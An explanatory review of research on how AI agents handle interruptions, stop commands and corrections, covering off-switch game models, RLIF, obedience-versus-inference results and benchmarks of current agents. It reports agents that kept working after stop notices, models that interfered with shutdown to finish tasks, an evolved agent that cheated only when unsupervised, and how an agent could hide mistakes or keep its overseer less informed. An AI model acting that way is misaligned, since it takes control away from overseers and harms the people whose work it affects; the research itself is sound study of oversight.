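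In a third task, the agents could exploit the reward without doing the job. A supervisor simulated each agent before letting it act for real, and aborted the run if it cheated. Q-learning cheated in both simulation and reality, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolved agent did the job in simulation but cheated in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low score, because its behaviour shows people that the reward is wrong.

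That is a good reason to ignore interruptions while developers are still testing an agent and can fix its reward. It is little help to the overseer of the shared folder, who would have to press stop a fourth time. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to make backups or finish a batch at a safe point. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that an agent that should prepare for interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution.

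### Learning from the moment someone steps in

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) take almost the opposite position. Their agent has no reward function for the task. It receives −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, and it learns to make interventions rare.

RLIF was meant to improve on methods that copy people's corrections. In the best-known of these, DAgger, an expert provides the right action for situations the robot gets into, and the robot learns to imitate it. The robot can then end up little better than the expert. But people can often recognise a mistake without being able to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash shows that something has gone wrong, but a car that copied her would learn to brake at the last moment. With RLIF, the low value of the final step spreads back to the steps that led to it,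 so the car can learn to avoid getting into that situation.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in simulation with experts of varying skill. The table shows results for the weakest expert in each task. A score of 100 equals the performance of a strong reference expert, and the last column gives the best result from four variants of DAgger.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, steps in at mistakes | RLIF, steps in at random | Best copying method |
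| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Agents did much better when experts stepped in at mistakes than when they stepped in at random, so the timing clearly carried information. But timing can't explain all of the agents' success, because the hopping agent did fairly well even when the timing was random. RLIF's advantage over copying the expert also shrank with better experts, and one DAgger variant slightly outscored RLIF on the walking task when the expert was strongest.

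The method also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes in total. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

RLIF requires an overseer who steps in at the right moments, though not necessarily a skilled one. In the simulations, the expert intervened with 95% probability if her own next action was better than the agent's by more than a set margin, and with 5% probability otherwise. When the researchers made her judgement of the actions less accurate, the agent learned less well.

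People who supervise software agents probably behave quite differently. In the Stanford coding data, users pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. The second row below describes an invented overseer who misses most mistakes, and both rows assume that one step in ten is bad.

| Overseer | Steps in at a bad step | Steps in at a good step | Chance the step was bad, if she steps in | Chance the step was bad, if she doesn't |
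| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated expert | 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Busy person | 10% | 1% | 53% | 9% |

When either a simulated expert or a busy person steps in, the agent has reason to suspect a mistake. They differ mainly in what the agent can learn when they don't. The simulated expert's silence nearly rules out a mistake, but the busy person's silence hardly changes the odds of one. If an agent overseen by the busy person scored every uninterrupted step as 0, it would treat most of its mistakes as acceptable.

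Even a clear interruption doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. At least 19% of the interruptions in Anthropic's data happened for other reasons, such as a user wanting to take the next step personally. RLIF would penalise the agent for those too.

The more serious problem, which worried Orseau and Armstrong, is that an agent trying to reduce interruptions can either make fewer mistakes or make them harder to see. A robot fitting a peg has little opportunity to hide its mistakes, but a software agent could delete the March files while its overseer is at lunch, or describe the deletions so vaguely that she doesn't object. Treating a correction as evidence about the goal, as in the off-switch game, avoids some of this danger. If the overseer stops such an agent, it learns that the deletion was probably bad, and it gains nothing if she fails to notice the next one.

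### Obeying or working out what she wants

An agent that treats orders as evidence may come to disagree with them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked when this is an advantage. In their model, a person orders a robot to take a particular action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot learns her preferences from her orders so far. Its autonomy advantage is the average reward it gains by making its own choice:

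Δ = E[R(the robot's action) − R(the action she ordered)]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but it takes longer to appear because her orders are harder to learn from. In the long run, the robot follows an order only if the order is right.

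Suppose an overseer decides which of 100 drafts to keep, and 20 of her decisions are slips. An obedient agent repeats all 20, while an agent that has worked out her rule of keeping anything a colleague has edited can correct them all.

Suppose she also keeps drafts that concern a legal dispute, and the agent cannot represent that reason. Ten of the 100 drafts concern the dispute, and no colleague has edited them. When she orders the agent to keep those ten, it treats her orders as mistakes and deletes the drafts.

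| Her slips per 100 orders | Errors if the agent obeys | Errors if it infers, with a correct model | Errors if it infers, without the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

By this count, even the flawed agent makes fewer errors than an agent that simply obeys if the overseer is careless, but twice as many if she is careful. This count also gives every error equal weight, although all ten of the flawed agent's errors were deletions of legal documents she had told it not to delete.

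The same thing happened in Milli and colleagues' simulations, where the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot that was missing some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than an obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have but still did better than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

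The way the robot estimates a person's preferences also matters. One method, maximum likelihood, chooses the preferences that make her orders most probable, ignoring the robot's prior beliefs. If any robot of this general kind would follow her first order, a maximum likelihood robot will too. It also takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how often she makes mistakes. The theoretically optimal robot combines her orders with its prior beliefs, and a wrong estimate of her error rate can change what it does. Maximum likelihood may therefore be safer in practice, even though it is slightly worse in theory.

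Milli and colleagues used this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. With the right features, it nearly always should, since it can usually find some preferences that make a single order sensible. If it often would have chosen differently, its model probably lacks something the person cares about, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

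### When the agent can't believe she means it

In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that the main result of the off-switch game can also fail if the robot's model contains errors. An uncertain robot defers because it expects to learn something about the value of its action from the person's decision. If its model wrongly rules out the possibility that she is right, it learns nothing from her decision and loses that reason to defer.

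Suppose an agent assumes that its overseer makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Each stop is then four times as likely if the deletions are harmful as if they are useful. If the agent starts by believing there is a 50% chance of harm, one stop raises that to 80%. If it starts at one in a million, it takes ten stops, each counted as separate evidence, to reach about 50%. If it starts at zero, no number of stops will change that estimate, and it has to treat every one as a mistake.

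Real interruptions are rarely independent evidence, since three stops in one afternoon may all come from the same misunderstanding. The calculation still gives agents a reason to avoid strong prior beliefs about what an overseer could want.

The basic game also depends on conditions that Garber and colleagues list in their review of later work. They credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing two of them: that the game lasts for one round and that human feedback has no cost. The second matters because, under the cost rule, an agent will sometimes act without asking when each question has a cost.

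The number of rounds matters because a shutdown stops the agent from doing anything else. Suppose an agent has 20 files to consider, and its overseer objects to deleting the first. If she can only approve each deletion or shut the agent down, an agent that maximises expected value may prefer to ignore the shutdown and ask about the other 19, since her objection to one file is weak evidence about the rest.

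Giving the overseer a third option, "not this one", to skip a single file removes much of this reason to resist. If she could have skipped one file but shut the agent down instead, she probably sees no value in it continuing with the others. Choosing the broader command is more informative when a narrower one was available, as it was when an overseer pressed Ctrl+C instead of Escape.

Deference becomes harder to predict with more than one agent. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots, each of which can act or hand its choice to a human. In one version, the robots are unsure whether the best action for each depends on what the other does, and a robot can become more willing to defer as the human becomes less reliable. So a designer can't assume that deference will rise and fall with the agents'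 trust in their overseer.

### When the overseer and the agent see different things

A rational overseer and a well-designed agent can still have trouble if each knows something the other doesn't. In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, the human and the agent want the same outcome and know the rules, but each sees only part of the facts.

In one of their examples, an agent writes code to delete some files from a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The code suits either the old version or the new one, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Running it has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

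| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. On version 1.0, saying yes is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0, saying yes is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The average over both versions is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

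The agent can do better by running old-version code without asking, which is worth (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average. It asks only about new-version code, which she refuses on 1.0 and accepts on 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The two kinds of code are equally likely, so the overall average is 1.75. The improvement comes from running code that suits her computer but that she would have refused.

The best plan has the agent bypass her half the time, even though neither of them has made a mistake. But if the agent can tell her which version its code is for, she can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones. The average then rises to 2, and the agent can ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to pass on everything it has seen can always defer without loss.

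Sharing only some of the information never makes the best achievable outcome worse, but it can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, there are three equally likely system versions and two kinds of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best to ask every time. She refuses any version beginning with 1 and agrees to 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the agent does best to run code A without asking, and the average rises to 1.33.

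This happens because she now says yes on version 1.1, where code B works well. Asking about code A therefore no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1, and asking on version 1.0 leads her to refuse code that would have gained 1. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the agent less information or let it send more messages, as long as it still couldn't tell her everything.

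These plans are the best available only if the payoffs capture everything the person cares about. She may value having the final say over her own files, for instance, which the payoffs in the table don't include. The examples show that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they occur in practice.

Another case is a person who infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked. Giving her more information can sometimes lead to a worse result, so an agent could have a reason to keep her less informed. That should worry anyone who relies on an agent's own reports to supervise it.

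How much a stop proves also depends on what the overseer knew. Suppose she stops a deletion because the filename looks important, but the agent has found an identical copy in the archive. Her stop is good evidence that she wants the file kept, but weak evidence that she would still object to the deletion if she knew about the copy. The agent should halt and tell her about it. If it carried on because it knew more than she did, it would be relying on the judgement she was trying to check. She might also know something the agent doesn't, such as a colleague's plan to empty the archive that evening.

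### What protects a user who can say stop

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a form of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. It shows that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, preserves the human's autonomy and avoids harming the user.

Obedience alone does not guarantee that shutdown instructions protect the user. An agent that obeys every stop can still do harm if nobody tells it to stop, or if it has persuaded the user that nothing is wrong. Stopping can also be harmful, as the half-finished database migration showed. For shutdown instructions to protect the user, the agent has to obey them without interfering with her judgement, shutting down has to be safe, and she has to give the instruction whenever continuing would hurt her.

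The last of these is demanding, because the overseer has to be watching, understand what the agent is doing and recognise harm before it happens. Summer Yue noticed the deletions and objected within minutes, but her agent kept going. In a shared folder, an overseer would more likely fail to notice in time, since someone who checks every ten minutes can't stop a deletion that takes a second. If she has to rely on the agent's own summaries, her protection also depends on how honest and complete they are.

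Developers can reduce these demands on the overseer. If every deletion goes to a recycle bin, she has days to notice a mistake instead of a second. They can also have the agent halt unless she approves, so her inattention causes delay rather than harm.

### The case for obeying anyway

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot can do better by inferring what a person wants than by following their orders, but they still recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Their proof requires a correct model of the person, and they think a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. They would let robots decide for themselves when to follow orders, but only in the long term.

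Based on the failures he described, Carey similarly argued for systems that would follow a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works, even if the agent's model of human values is partly wrong. Supporters of fixed stop controls want much the same thing.

The earlier estimates of harm also favour obedience. On those estimates, carrying on after a stop is better than halting only if there is less than a 4.8% chance that the overseer really wants a halt. An agent can be that confident only by trusting its model of her. If she does want a halt in even one in twenty of the cases where the agent feels sure she doesn't, overriding her does more harm than it prevents.

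Another way to secure obedience is to change what the agent wants. Clark accepts that his argument about overrides doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, which Elliott Thornley has proposed creating. These agents have no preference between certain outcomes, such as an earlier and a later shutdown, so they have no reason to give anything up to get one instead of the other. They could then obey a stop without first deciding whether the overseer was right.

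When the overseer interrupts, the agent can halt at once, whether or not it understands why. It can then consider what she could see, how often she steps in by mistake and whether she could have given a narrower command. If she pressed stop three times in the March folder, the agent might begin the next day by asking her about those files and leave them until last. If it had misread her, she would only have to answer one unnecessary question.

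The case for obedience is weaker when the order is to do something. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. If an overseer spent an afternoon protecting the March folder and the next day orders the agent to delete all of it, the order could easily be a slip. The agent should check with her before it deletes anything.

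## How well current agents respond to interruptions

An agent can stop every time it is interrupted and still misjudge what to do next. Researchers have begun to test how agents respond to interruptions, but nearly all of these tests use messages that make it fairly clear what the user wants.

### Changing a web task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks in which the user changes the request while the agent is working. The tasks take place on imitations of real sites, such as a forum, a map and an online shop. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request to make it incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, then wrote a message to correct it. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a mistaken one, and a retraction drops an unnecessary condition. The researchers reviewed the messages by hand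 to check that the agent needed them.

The agent first carries out the flawed request from start to finish. The software then replays the first 60% of that run, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. When the message was an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks within 30 more actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44% and Mistral Large 3 in 23%. Three other models fell between Sonnet and Mistral.

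Zou and colleagues compared these results with runs in which the agent never received the message but still had to satisfy the corrected request. The paper's counts give these rates for Opus 4.5:

| Type of message | Success without the message | Success with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

An agent that is never told about a wrong detail almost always fails, but an agent given an extra condition may still reach the right answer. When the agent does receive the message, it succeeds about equally often for all three types of interruption, so task difficulty may limit the scores more than the interruption does. To test this, the researchers would also need to run the agent with the correct request from the start.

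Agents sometimes failed a task after receiving a message, although they had succeeded without one. When the message added to the task, this happened once for Opus 4.5 and five times for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's five failures were a small share of the 165 tasks, but more than a third of the 14 it had completed without the message. Across all six models, 20 of 105 successes became failures. Some of these failures were probably due to chance, since an agent may also fail a task on a second attempt when nobody interrupts.

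Other errors came from outdated assumptions. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the old starting point still affected the route, so the agent reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point on the map and recalculated. An agent deleting files from the shared folder could make the same mistake if it agreed to leave the March files alone but kept working from a deletion list that included them.

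The researchers also tested requests that needed up to three messages to correct. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three. Zou and colleagues take the drop as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but it amounts to only one task out of 165.

InterruptBench uses only clear messages, because each one had to lead to a known right answer. It therefore measures how well an agent adapts once it knows what the user wants, not how well it interprets an unclear message such as "wait". It also delivers each message between two actions, while a real product may hold the message until the turn ends.

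### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so an interruption can arrive before the model has decided what to do. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied this with maths and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, which they released in October 2025 and presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

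They stopped each model at points between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning. They then made it answer immediately, asked it to hurry, or gave it a correction to the problem. Each kind of interruption had a typical failure:

| Interruption | Typical failure | Largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced end to the reasoning | Leakage: the model goes on reasoning inside its answer | Answers up to 10 times as long |
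| Request to hurry | Panic: the model drops its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly | Accuracy down by up to 30% |
| Correction to the problem | Self-doubt: the model questions the correction and keeps to the old version | Accuracy down by up to 60%, when the correction came late |

In programming tasks, leakage sometimes took the form of long comments in the code. Panic occurred mostly on harder problems. Panic would be a concern in the shared folder, where an agent could respond to an overseer's "this is too slow" by skipping the comparison that shows whether two drafts are duplicates.

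Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors that followed corrections, and it attributed roughly 80% of them to self-doubt. In one case of self-doubt, a problem let judges give a score from 0 to y, and a correction changed the lowest score to 1. The model kept returning to the original wording, although it had been instructed to expect and use updates.

A short addition to the model's reasoning included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", written as if by the model itself. This addition removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the harder maths and programming problems. Taking in a correction this way also usually required less reasoning than starting again.

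The remedy works only if the software can identify who sent the correction. Adding the sentence is appropriate when the overseer typed the message into her own chat window. But if the software added it to an instruction from a web page, the model would fail to treat that instruction as suspect.

The main results come from three fairly small open-weight models, as companies that sell access to larger models generally don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Larger models may handle corrections better, since the smallest of three Qwen3 models handled them badly even on simple problems, while the other two responded appropriately. The models also had no tools, so an error could produce a wrong answer but couldn't delete a file.

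### Asking a working agent to halt

The tests so far let the agent finish its task in some form. There is less evidence about how agents respond when asked to stop and leave a task unfinished. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless job of logging in to a server and reporting on its disk space, memory and workload. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop and run nothing more, either as a message in the conversation or at the end of a command's output.

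OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept working in all 40 runs despite a notice asking them to stop. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output. When it was in the conversation, they always acknowledged it, but usually only after finishing the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the notice only in the output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

Munirathinam then put the notice in tool output during a simulated task and tested six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of their 100 runs.

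Carrying on wasn't necessarily wrong in those runs, because text in a command's output may come from anyone. The runs with the notice in the conversation are more worrying, because the models recognised the request and finished the job anyway. But there were only 20 such runs, on two models from 2024. A model with two or three harmless commands left may also have had little reason to stop.

In other runs of the simulated task, ordinary software watched for the notice and ended the run itself. It worked in all 120 runs and never stopped a run that had no notice. Munirathinam regards this as an engineering check and not a finding about behaviour, because the software never gives the model a chance to continue, which is also the argument for fixed stop commands.

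Outside experiments, agents have also kept going when people tried to stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, includes the OpenClaw incident and a case at an Australian telecommunications company, where a bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake and continued while staff tried to stop it.

### Resistance or conflicting instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that when models were told partway through a task that they were about to be shut down, some interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that models resist shutdown or that their instructions conflicted.

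Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a July 2025 analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, supports the second explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work through a series of maths problems and submit its answers at the end. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. A shutdown would prevent it from finishing the user's task.

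A run counted as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately. Each version was run 1,000 times.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | During the task | 100% |
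| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | During the task | 100% |
| Nothing | After the task | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs when given the clearer instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to complete the task and couldn't tell which instruction took priority. They see the results as evidence of a risk of accidents, but as little evidence that models value their own survival.

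Ranking the instructions accounts for only part of the rise from 84% to 100%. The new wording also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept the shutdown. A perfect score over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind accepts that failures could return with more runs or a different setup.

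A reader of the analysis objected that the instruction "you must comply" was already fairly clear, since someone who had agreed to give up their pen if asked during a maths quiz wouldn't normally try to keep it. A member of the team replied that the model often seemed to treat the task as something more like an escape room, where a warning that the game will end early may be part of the puzzle. In the version where the model was told it had to comply, it considered this possibility in 89% of the runs in which it didn't comply at once.

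The original testers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They too attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to finish the task. Their later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The strength and clarity of the instruction affected how often models interfered with shutdown, but some still did so in up to 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to.

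The testers also say that the wording that worked for Google DeepMind didn't bring the rate to zero in every model they tried. They add that a determined researcher can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so one successful prompt doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred. This criticism is fair, but the run in which the shutdown came after the task supports Google DeepMind's explanation without a special prompt.

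The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how reliably clear instructions prevent the behaviour, and less about its cause. That cause is also a problem for ordinary corrections. An overseer who types "stop" has usually asked for the work herself, so her new instruction conflicts with her earlier one. She will assume that the new one takes priority, but an agent trained to finish tasks may not treat it that way.

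An overseer could tell an agent beforehand that a stop always takes priority. However, Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

### Results for newer models

Most of the models above were old by late 2026. The newest appear in a test of coding agents by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*. The software saves an agent's work at one of nine points and continues it twice from there, once with no change and once with a change that affects the task. All 17 agents did worse after a change, including the four strongest:

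| Model | Success with no change | Success after a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% |

These figures only partly concern corrections. Three of the twelve types of change involve a new constraint, feedback on the work or a revised goal. The rest include edits by colleagues, tools that start working differently and evidence that goes out of date.

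The scoring also exaggerates the drop. An agent must pass every applicable check, and a change adds more checks, such as whether the agent looked at the current state again before finishing. For two of the twelve types, all 17 agents scored zero on a measure that normally required success both with and without the change. Those zeros may reflect strict checks as much as the agents' ability.

One case shows that late corrections can be hard to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol received a cancellation after it had caused an effect outside its workspace. It compensated for that effect but failed a check on whether it had preserved the rest of the workspace. Similarly, an agent working in a shared folder might restore a deleted draft but lose a colleague's edits to another file.

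Changes that users make directly seem easier to handle. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests coding agents while a user edits the code they are working on. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 79.2%. The type of change partly explains the gap between the two benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 61% on SWE-Shift's paired measure when a user changed the code, but only 16% when a new constraint emerged.

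Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the weaker agents recover by telling them that something had changed, showing them the current state and removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the paired score by 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the old conversation helped most for four of the five agents. This creates a dilemma for an overseer, because the old conversation may contain rules she wants the agent to keep as well as assumptions she wants it to drop.

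### What a test of unclear signals would vary

No published benchmark seems to test how agents interpret ambiguous corrections while they work, though one may exist. The closest evidence concerns ambiguous instructions at the start of a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes requests with verbs such as "finalize", which could mean save or send, and "clear", which could mean archive or delete. In five such cases, no model pointed out the ambiguity. Some happened to choose the less risky meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

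Voice researchers have gone further in separating the reasons for an interruption. *IHBench* (2026) distinguishes, among others, users who are impatient, who correct something they said earlier, and who object to a request. Each calls for a different response. But the users in its examples make their reasons fairly plain, as in "Actually wait, use my work email instead".

A test of ambiguity could keep the word "wait" the same and vary what the overseer means by it. She might want the agent to stop, pause, undo its last action or explain itself. In half the cases, the earlier conversation would settle which of these she meant, and in the other half it would leave the question open. A good agent would act in the first half and ask in the second. Researchers could also vary:

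- how many actions the agent completes between the one she objects to and her message
- whether the agent can reverse its next action
- whether she had a narrower control, such as a key that skips one file
- whether she or a colleague sent the message
- how often she has interrupted by mistake before

To judge how well an agent responds to an unclear correction, researchers would need to know what the overseer meant. They could give volunteers a private goal, let them watch an agent work and record what they type when it goes wrong. These messages would be less tidy than corrections that a language model was asked to write with one right answer. Records of real sessions could supply more examples, such as an interruption Baumann and colleagues found in which the user repeated the original request.

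The test should also score whether the agent stopped when asked separately from whether it finished the task. *HODAgent* (2026) compares two robot agents that guided a visitor through a building. Midway, the visitor asked the agent to stop immediately and wait. Both agents reached every destination and passed the task, but a judge found that one had not respected the request. *Voice Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes stopping speech from cancelling the action behind it, and finds that current benchmarks give clearer evidence about whether an agent stops speaking than about whether it correctly changes its planned action.

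*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) offers a possible scoring scheme for ambiguous goals. It gives 40% of the marks for changing nothing before the user clarifies the request, 25% for asking or safely deferring, and the remaining 35% for keeping any investigation within bounds and avoiding other violations. An agent that stopped to ask about everything could get full marks, so a test of corrections would also need to penalise needless questions and stops.

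Accuracy alone would be a poor measure because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an overseer types "wait" in 100 trials. In 70 she wants the agent to stop its current action, and in 30 she only wants an explanation while it continues. The table uses the earlier losses of 5 for a false stop and 1 for asking her a question that she answers correctly. The loss for a missed stop is 100 when the agent is deleting files and 2 when it is renaming them.

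| Agent | Missed stops | False stops | Questions | Loss when deleting | Loss when renaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always continues | 70 | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 140 |
| Always halts | 0 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Interprets, and is right 90% of the time | 7 | 3 | 0 | 715 | 29 |

When renaming files, an agent that interprets "wait" correctly 90% of the time does much better than one that always halts or one that always asks. When deleting files, it does far worse than either, and it would have to be right about 98.6% of the time to match the agent that always asks.
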